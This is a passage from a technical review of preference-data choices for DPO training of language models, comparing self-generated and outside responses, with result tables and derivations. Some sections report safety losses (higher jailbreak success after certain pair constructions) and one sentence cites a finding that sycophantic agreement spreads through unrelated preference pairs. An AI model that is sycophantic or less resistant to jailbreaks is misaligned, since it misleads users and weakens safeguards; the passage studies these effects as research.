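*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used DPO to improve two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter aya-3B. The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had each model write 64 responses to every prompt. A reward model trained only on English preferences scored the responses. For each prompt, the chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. For example, if a prompt's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the rejected response is the one with the score nearest 4.

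They then trained EuroLLM on aya-3B's responses. The table shows how EuroLLM's scores changed on EuroEval, a collection of language-understanding and knowledge tests, after training on all seven languages together. The SFT columns show the result of fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

| Language | DPO, own responses | DPO, aya-3B's responses | SFT, own responses | SFT, aya-3B's responses |
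|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −6.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −6.0 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | +5.0 | −7.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −6.8 |

With DPO, EuroLLM scored higher in five languages when trained on its own responses than on aya-3B's, but the average advantage was only 0.2 points. The source mattered far more for SFT, where training on aya-3B's responses lowered EuroLLM's score by almost 7 points. DPO also caused little forgetting with either source. Its largest loss in the table is 1.3 points, whereas SFT on the translated reference answers lowered scores in every language, by 3.8 to 9.9 points. The clearest DPO result in favour of EuroLLM's own responses came from training on Italian alone.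 The Italian score rose by 3.6 points with EuroLLM's own responses and fell by 0.5 with aya-3B's. But that score is based on three test sets, and it fell when EuroLLM trained on its own responses in all languages together.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the data's origin rather than its quality. Their swap cannot separate the two, because aya-3B is also the weaker model and started behind EuroLLM in every language, by 2.7 to 16.6 points. They write that the effect appears regardless of which model supplies the off-policy data, but they report only this one swap. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses would be more informative. If origin matters more than quality, aya-3B should learn less from those responses than from its own, even though a better model wrote them.

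The swap may also have given EuroLLM pairs with less difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In the main experiments, the researchers sampled EuroLLM at a temperature of 0.7 and aya-3B at 0.1, and the lower temperature makes repeated responses to a prompt much more alike. EuroLLM's pairs would have had this smaller difference if the researchers reused the aya-3B responses for the swap.

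On the same tests, self-sampling changed aya-3B's scores by only −0.5 to +0.6 points. Scores rose in 7 of 14 settings according to the results table, but in 11 according to the text. Both models improved more clearly on open-ended prompts. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the trained EuroLLM beat its starting version in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the trained aya-3B won 56% to 66%. A second judge gave smaller margins and preferred the original aya-3B in Danish and English. The swap results cover only EuroEval, so they leave out open-ended tasks, where self-sampling helped most.

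Sampling new responses during training brought no further gain. On the Danish tests, online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting checkpoint's score, while offline DPO on that checkpoint's responses gained about 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues call this result suggestive because the online run covered one language and drew 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

### Rejecting the model's own response in safety training

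Who wrote the responses made a much larger difference in safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first went through SFT on a mixture of general and safety data. The researchers then built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety prompts and trained every model on each set.

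To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of its responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of responses rated 5. They also report a keyword measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase. The table averages both measures over the six models, and lower values mean safer responses.

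| Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis for the label | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | Reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Pool of 11 models | Same pool | Reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | Human judgment | 26% | 74% |
| Pool of the six trained models | Same pool | Reward model | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Author | 54% | 77% |
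| Larger open model | Model's own | Author | 55% | 85% |
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Model's own | Author | 57% | 86% |

The three datasets that always rejected the model's own response gave the worst results on both measures. By GPT-4o's ratings, they led to roughly four times as many successful attacks as pairs of the model's own responses. The pattern also held with prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data.

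The evidence that a model's own pairs are the safest choice is weaker. They had the lowest rate for all six models under GPT-4o's ratings, but for three of the models their lead over the 11-model pool was only 2 or 3 points, well within sampling error for 100 requests. On the keyword measure, the 11-model pool did better. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since a response can be harmless without containing a refusal phrase. Still, the results for a varied pool with a competent labeller were much closer to those for self-sampling than to those for the datasets labelled by author.

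Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison with 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback. Averaged over the six models and five benchmarks, every dataset produced a score of 56% or 57%. Multi-model data therefore showed no overall advantage, although the paper's abstract credits it with better general performance. The benchmarks consist mainly of multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, so they may miss differences in free-form answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models averaged 52% after training on pairs with GPT-4o's response as chosen and 46% after training on their own pairs.

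### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the safety failure to superficial cues. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model wrote every rejected one, the model can lower its loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about safety. When they trained on such pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model had written both responses. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost perfectly, but it often confused chosen and rejected responses when both came from the model.

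This would limit learning because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Once the model can tell the two authors apart, the pairs have almost no further influence, regardless of what they could teach about safety.

The researchers could not find the cue responsible. Training one model on pairs with human-preferred chosen responses had led to a 51% attack success rate. When they edited those pairs to match the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, the rate was 49%. It was 53% when they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt, and 60% when they removed stray formatting. Across all the models and datasets, the models were safest when the classifier was moderately successful at separating chosen from rejected responses. But the datasets differed in many other ways, so this relationship does not establish a cause.

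The labels may also explain the damage, because a rule that always rejects the model's own response also rejects good responses. All six models had already received safety training, so some of their responses were presumably appropriate refusals, and DPO would have made those refusals less likely. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates fall sharply after training on pairs that often contained two refusals. Having a reward model choose between GPT-4o's response and the trained model's would show how much of the damage comes from the labelling rule. Wang and colleagues describe such variants, but their full table of safety results does not include them.

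Pairing a model's own response with someone else's has caused trouble outside safety as well, as in the mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues.

### Learning from two weaker authors

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues also labelled responses according to which model wrote them, but they took both responses from outside models. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. They hypothesized that a model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two responses even if it could write better ones itself.

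They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using about 265,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. The comparison model had trained on Tülu 3's original GPT-4o-labelled pairs. The table gives average scores over 11 capability benchmarks and six safety benchmarks, and higher is better for both.

| Preference data | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 92.6 |
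| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 85.5 |

The best set of small-model pairs raised the capability average by 6.2 points and slightly outperformed the Tülu 3 data. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses in that set, averaged 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before training. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points lower than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but pairs with its responses as chosen still helped. Labelling by model size agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of the pairs in the best set, and replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's changed the average only slightly, to 62.9.

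A controlled experiment shows how DPO can push a model beyond its training examples. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three sections reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. Pairs with three sections on both sides left the average nearly unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference and continued far past three sections. DPO can therefore amplify a difference in style as readily as one in quality, which is the risk Wang and colleagues describe.

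Geng and colleagues analyse the effect mathematically for a linear classifier. Suppose a vector $\theta^*$ of length 1 gives the correct classification rule, and two teachers with vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, also of length 1, supply the chosen and rejected labels. On a simplified preference loss, the student's average update points along

$$v=\theta_c-\theta_r.$$

The part of $v$ that points towards the correct rule is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, where each $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between that teacher's vector and $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen teachers make errors mostly unrelated to the student's, so the useful part usually outweighs the errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs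 with 70% and 60% accuracy improve a student with 80% accuracy.

In the same formula, if the rejected label comes from the student itself and the student's starting vector $\theta_0$ also has length 1, the update direction becomes $\theta_c-\theta_0$, which points from the student to the chosen teacher. The student begins by becoming more like that teacher, including in its errors. With two outside teachers, any error they share cancels out of the update. A language model is far more complicated, but this is a plausible reason why two models from the same family make a better pair than two from different families.

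### The size of the gap between the two authors

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. Capability after training rose with the average quality gap between the responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further made little difference.

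Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. During training, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, so the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour that the two models shared. The DeepMind experiment with pairs of excellent responses and Zephyr's first round on Sun and colleagues' Llama-3 pairs fit the same pattern.

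*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea at a larger scale. Its developers paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO on these pairs raised a ten-benchmark average from 70.3 to 72.9, while further SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5. The model had already learned from stronger data, so imitating Qwen3 32B hurt it, but the contrast with a much weaker model was still useful.

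For the general chat model, the developers compared several outside sources, starting from a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer, stronger models with a GPT judge | 55.4 |
| Same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
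| Last two datasets combined | 60.4 |

Replacing the older generators with better ones did not improve results until Olmo's developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse. This is good evidence that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the average quality of outside responses. It does not show that outside responses are better than the model's own, because the comparison did not include a dataset of Olmo's own pairs.

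The nearest test of that kind is in *Decomposing the Delta*, where Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems. Every rejected response came from a weak 3-billion-parameter model, s1-3B, while the source of the chosen responses varied among six models, including Nemotron-8B itself. Mathematics scores changed little with the source of the chosen responses, but scores on science and programming tests rose steadily with the gap in ability between the two models that produced each pair. Lee and colleagues do not describe Nemotron-8B's own responses as an exception to this trend. A judge also rated the reasoning steps in those responses as no more coherent, relative to s1-3B's, than steps by the similarly capable s1-32B. The results suggest that the source of the chosen responses matters mainly through its ability, but every rejected response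 still came from a model other than Nemotron-8B.

### When authorship predicts the label

The success of delta learning is awkward for the style explanation, because its datasets also let a model predict every label from the author. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this weakness does limit the method. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen author's responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and let $p_r$ be the share for the rejected author. If the two authors write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature can predict the labels with accuracy

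$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, the classifier is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this. When many models write the responses, one that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so bullet points become less informative. They stay informative if better models tend to use more of them.

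On mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another, where chance is 50%. Policies trained on data from a single pair of generators predicted their training labels much more accurately than policies trained on judged responses from many models, but performed worse on benchmarks. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

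This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on pairs in which the Qwen 2.5 3B response was preferred to the 1.5B response. They gained 5.0 points, slightly more than with the original judged data. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies used different generators, trained model sizes and versions of the DPO loss. Differences in response length cannot fully explain it, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results from pairs of OLMo 2 models whose responses were similar in length.

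They then drew responses from nine models and labelled them by each model's general benchmark performance, without a judge. This improved on the average single-pair result for three of four trained models. Gemma2-2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All four still did much worse than with judged data, so judging each response seems to matter in addition to using a variety of models. Similarly, in the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues, using a pool of models with a reward model worked far better than labelling by authorship.

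### Task, starting model and the missing comparison

The safety results from delta learning agree with those from *More is Less* more closely than they appear to from the headline numbers. Among the datasets used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, those that improved capability most also reduced safety most. When trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model still refused 96% of plainly unsafe requests, but its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. On the same jailbreak tests, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 and the 1.5B model scores 71.1. The preferred responses therefore came from the more capable but less safe model, so the difference that improved mathematics worked against safety.

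Geng and colleagues also suspect that the prompts contributed to the loss of safety, since the judged Tülu 3 pairs reduced it too. DPO does not always reduce safety, as the average for *Olmo 3*'s 7-billion-parameter chat model barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.9, though the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Other traits may pass from one model to another in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can spread through unrelated pairs.

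The starting model probably explains much of the difference in capability gains. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had received no preference training, so any reasonable pairs were likely to improve it more than they would a finished chat model. When Geng and colleagues trained the finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs from weaker models, its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.5. When they used its own responses as chosen and those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as rejected, the average rose to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Results from the two sources differed by 0.2 points on this model, about as much as they did on average for EuroLLM under DPO.

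Neither Geng and colleagues nor the Olmo developers report training the same SFT checkpoint on labelled pairs of its own responses. Their gains show that outside pairs can work very well, but not that they work better than self-sampling would have. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and judge for both sources and match the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. That gap is hard to match by self-sampling alone, because a competent model rarely writes anything as bad as a 0.6-billion-parameter model's responses.

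## Mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs

Li and Khashabi trained the same starting checkpoint on its own responses and, separately, on other models' responses, with the same prompts and labeller. This is close to the comparison missing from the delta learning experiments. They ran it on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint that Geng and colleagues had improved with pairs from small Qwen models, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. Training on an equal mixture of the two kinds of responses, a method they call SimpleMix, did better than training on either kind alone.

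### Two sources under one labeller

The prompts and the off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. The starting checkpoint generated new responses for the on-policy pairs before training. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses from both sources, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses.

The source of the pairs made little difference across all AlpacaEval 2.0 questions. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.23% with off-policy pairs and 15.17% with on-policy pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27.87% with off-policy pairs and 27.28% with on-policy pairs. Li and Khashabi did not match the quality gap within pairs across the two sources, but these results give no reason to expect a large overall advantage for either.

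In earlier work, PPO's largest gain over DPO had been on grade-school mathematics, and Tang and colleagues had found the smallest online advantage on Chatbot Arena, the most general of their datasets. The hypothesis was therefore that on-policy pairs help when an answer is objectively right or wrong and make little difference on open-ended tasks. To test it, the researchers had GPT-4o mini sort AlpacaEval's 805 questions into 16 categories and compared four of them. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

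| Type of question | On-policy win rate minus off-policy win rate |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.02 points |
| Mathematics | +5.72 points |
| Creative writing | −2.85 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 points |

The directions of the differences fit the hypothesis, but the samples are small. The 16 categories average about 50 questions each, and a win rate of 30% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points. With 100 questions, it would still be 4.6 points. Any of the four differences could be due to chance, and the two negative ones are especially weak grounds for preferring off-policy pairs in creative work.

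The measure is also an odd one for mathematics and coding, because the judge does not run the code or check the result against a key. Li and Khashabi's eight other benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense and instruction following, so they do not separately test coding and test very little mathematics. The researchers found that the advantage of on-policy pairs did not grow with answer length, so it was not simply a benefit for tasks that need long responses.

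### An equal mixture and its headline gain

SimpleMix draws pairs from the on-policy and off-policy datasets with equal probability and keeps the total number of pairs the same, so it leaves out half of each dataset. Both responses in a pair come from the same source, unlike in the mixed pairs that caused problems in the safety and mathematics experiments.

The comparison included two more elaborate methods. HyPO is offline DPO with an added KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) introduced DPO-Mix-P, which samples pairs from blends of the current model and the reference model. The researchers repeated all the runs on HelpSteer2, a dataset of mostly user-written prompts with responses from Nemotron models, Mixtral and human writers. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

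| Training | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| SimpleMix | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

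SimpleMix had the highest win rate in every column. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 6.03 over on-policy and off-policy DPO, but that figure matches the results for Tülu-3-8B-SFT alone. On that model, SimpleMix beat the average of the two single-source runs by 5.94 points on UltraFeedback and 6.11 on HelpSteer2. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the improvements were about 1.8 and 4.2 points, or 3.0 on average, and the average over both models is 4.5. The abstract also reports an improvement of 3.05 over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, which again matches Tülu-3-8B-SFT alone. The corresponding improvement for Llama is 1.8.

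The result for the SFT checkpoint is convincing, since a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the mixture beat the better single source by only 1.5 points, about one standard error, and the main results don't include the spread across repeated runs, so that result is not convincing. Averaged over the eight other benchmarks, the mixture led the better single source by 0.4 to 1.1 points. For Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback, about half of that lead came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper does not explain why both single-source runs lost about 5 points on MMLU while the mixture lost almost none.

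Li and Khashabi attribute the gain to complementary strengths, with on-policy pairs helping on reasoning and off-policy pairs on open-ended tasks. That would explain a mixture that scores between the two sources on each type of task, but not why Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 12 points from the mixture and only about 6 from the same number of pairs from either source. Something about having both kinds of pair must have made training more effective.

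### Diversity, filtering and the ratio

Responses from many models are more varied than samples from one, so diversity is an obvious candidate explanation. To test this, the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature or prompting it for an answer unlike its earlier ones.

| Training responses | Length-controlled win rate | Average reward |
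|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.94% | −9.44 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.77% | −10.56 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.18% | −10.77 |
| Prompted to differ | 21.41% | −10.75 |
| SimpleMix | 29.41% | −3.39 |

Forcing variety lowered the quality of the responses and did not help, so variety alone does not explain SimpleMix's benefit. But SimpleMix's responses also scored far higher with the reward model. The test therefore cannot show whether SimpleMix benefited from better responses, variety among good ones, or both.

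A filtering experiment suggests that the quality of off-policy pairs matters. Li and Khashabi trained the same Llama model on 10% to 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, selected in one of four ways: highest total reward, highest probability under the starting model, largest reward gap, or least similarity between the two responses. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. Mixing the top 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal number of on-policy pairs also gave better results than using unfiltered off-policy pairs.

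This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that closeness to the starting model matters most. However, Li and Khashabi measured closeness by summing the log-probabilities of the two responses. Each extra token lowers this sum, so unless they corrected for length, the filter would have favoured short responses as well as those close to the starting model.

They also varied the ratio of the two sources while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. An equal split gave the highest win rate for both models on UltraFeedback. That is a reasonable default for similar pairs, but the best ratio presumably depends on each source's quality. The filtering result shows that improving one source changes how well the mixture can perform.

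### DPO-Mix-P's sampler

DPO-Mix-P uses no responses from other models, although Li and Khashabi group it with methods that combine on-policy and off-policy data. Shi and colleagues designed it to make gradient descent on the DPO loss converge faster.

Let $z$ be the gap between two responses' implicit rewards, and let $\delta$ be the true reward gap minus $z$. Training should bring $\delta$ to zero for every pair. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average update from a pair is proportional to $\sigma(z+\delta)-\sigma(z)$, which is roughly $\sigma'(z)\,\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The slope $\sigma'(z)$ is 0.25 at $z=0$ but only 0.105 at $z=2$, so the same error gets a weaker correction once the model separates the two responses widely. Sampling each pair in proportion to

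$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

cancels this difference. The constant 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly from all responses. The exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response has probability proportional to $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$ and the other to $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)^{\beta}$. The sampler mixes the two kinds of pair.

With the right learning rate, the part of the error proportional to $\delta$ then disappears at each step, leaving only a part proportional to $\delta^2$. Shi and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, compared with $0.588^T$ for uniform sampling. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.0000002 and 0.07. The proof assumes exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for every response, so it does not account for how a language model generalises from one response to another. They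 also prove that with noisy gradients, the error falls quickly only until it reaches the scale of the noise.

Sampling uniformly from all possible text is infeasible, so the practical version replaces the uniform distribution with the current model. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$. For example, if there are only two possible responses and training has raised the probability of A from 30% to 60%, the first distribution amplifies the change and gives A a probability of about 74%, while the second partly reverses it and gives A about 45%. For real text, the sampler approximates these distributions by combining the current and reference models' scores for each next token.

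Shi and colleagues tested it over three rounds of iterative DPO on two datasets. On Safe-RLHF, its final win rate against the reference model was 80.7%, compared with 78.3% for on-policy sampling and 73.3% for sampling from the reference model. On Iterative-Prompt, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, and the 0.9-point lead over on-policy sampling was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers used the same reward model to label the training pairs and to determine the wins, and they ran no public benchmark.

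The SimpleMix experiments are therefore a useful outside check. In them, DPO-Mix-P beat on-policy DPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and the plain mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs beat DPO-Mix-P by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Better sampling from the model itself helped, but other models' responses provided a benefit that better sampling did not.

### The quality of the chosen response

Those responses may help simply by giving the model better examples of what to write. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that how well DPO works depends largely on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the rejected ones. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from several sources and ranked them with the reward model Li and Khashabi used. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of these responses, averaging the results of three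 runs for each.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% |
| Best | Second-best | 33.6% |
| Best | Middle | 34.2% |
| Best | Second-worst | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Second-best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second-worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Using the best response instead of the second-worst as the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Using the worst response instead of the second-best as the rejected response raised it by only 2.9 points, even though the reward changed more (5.3 points compared with 4.0).

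A better chosen response also widens the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. When they kept the chosen responses and nearly halved the average gap, from 3.54 to 1.92, the win rate fell by 1.4 points. When they kept the gap at about 3.5 and raised the reward of the chosen responses by 2.2, the win rate rose by 8.7 points. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters for chat.

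The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on instruction following, where going from the second-worst to the best chosen response added only about 1 point. This helps reconcile these results with those of Geng and colleagues, who mostly measured capabilities other than chat and found little benefit from improving the chosen responses beyond the model's own level. Pan and colleagues also never trained on pairs of almost equal quality, which had lowered performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

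When the chosen response was the best of five, mostly or entirely off-policy training raised the win rate of Tülu-3-8B-SFT by more than 20 points, while SimpleMix raised it by 12. These figures are not directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues trained for two epochs instead of one and generated answers differently for the benchmark. Still, a trainer with access to several good outside models may gain more from choosing their best responses than from mixing in the model's own.

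### What the theory says about chosen responses

Pan and colleagues support their claim with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, that policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model's responses would have the same distribution as the chosen responses. The researchers conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses it was trained on.

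The formula does not support that conclusion at the values of $\beta$ people use. Suppose good responses make up 60% of the chosen data and 50% of both the rejected data and the reference model's output. At $\beta=1$, the trained model writes good responses 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions is raised to the power of 10, and the share rises to 98%. Because the formula depends on this ratio, a model can learn from pairs written by two models weaker than itself. The claim about the chosen response therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theory.

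Their second argument concerns a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes a new rejected response at every step. The DPO gradient contains $\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, with a weight that is close to 1/2 while the implicit rewards are small. Averaged over the model's own samples, $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is exactly zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The push away from the rejected responses therefore cancels on average, and only the pull towards the chosen ones remains. Including the next term in the approximation gives

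$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right),$$

which is SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

In an experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on the other benchmarks, as the theory predicts.

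The paper's abstract says only that "an online DPO setting" reduces to supervised training, but the setting is unusual. In ordinary online DPO, the rejected responses are the worse of the model's own samples, so the push away from them does not cancel out. The approximation also becomes less accurate as training widens the gap between the implicit rewards. When the rejected responses are sampled once from the starting checkpoint, as in the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues, the push away from them cancels out only until training changes the weights.

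### Reweighting pairs by their current probability

A trainer can also keep the off-policy pairs and give more weight to those that resemble the model's own output. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derive this weighting from a thought experiment. Suppose the trainer repeatedly sampled pairs of responses from the current model and kept only those already labelled in the dataset. Over many samples, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. Multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that product has the same effect without any sampling.

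The exact product is unusable for long responses, because it is tiny and varies enormously between pairs. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) therefore replaces each probability with an average per token. It also corrects for the fact that models are more certain on some prompts than others. At each position, it divides the token's probability by $\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, the probability that a token sampled from the model would have on average. The weight of a response is

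$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

and the weight of a pair is the product of its two responses' weights. The gradient treats these weights as constants.

For example, suppose we have two pairs of 100-token responses. The responses in the first pair read much like the model's own and have weights of 0.95 and 0.90, so the pair's weight is 0.855. The responses in the second pair came from a model with a different style and have weights of 0.60 and 0.50, so the pair's weight is 0.30. At the start of training, DPO would give both pairs the same influence, but WPO gives the first nearly three times as much. Without the averaging over tokens, and with equal model certainty on both prompts, the ratio would be $2.85^{100}$, or about $10^{45}$, and the second pair would have almost no effect. The weights used in practice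 therefore differ much less than the thought experiment implies. They give more influence to pairs that resemble the model's own output, but they cannot supply good responses that the dataset lacks.

Zhou and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Mistral checkpoint that Sun and colleagues call Zephyr-7B, with five runs per setting. The average length-controlled win rate rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for Mistral, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3. Both differences are much larger than the spread between runs. Without the correction for certainty, WPO reached only 22.0% for Mistral.

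They then weighted pairs by only one of the two responses. Using only the rejected response's weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen response's weight usually did worse than plain DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which pushing down responses the model would hardly ever write causes the harm. It is also compatible with Pan and colleagues' results. A good chosen response can be useful even if the model would rarely write it, while a rejected response is more useful if it is a mistake the model makes.

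### Pairs with one response from each source

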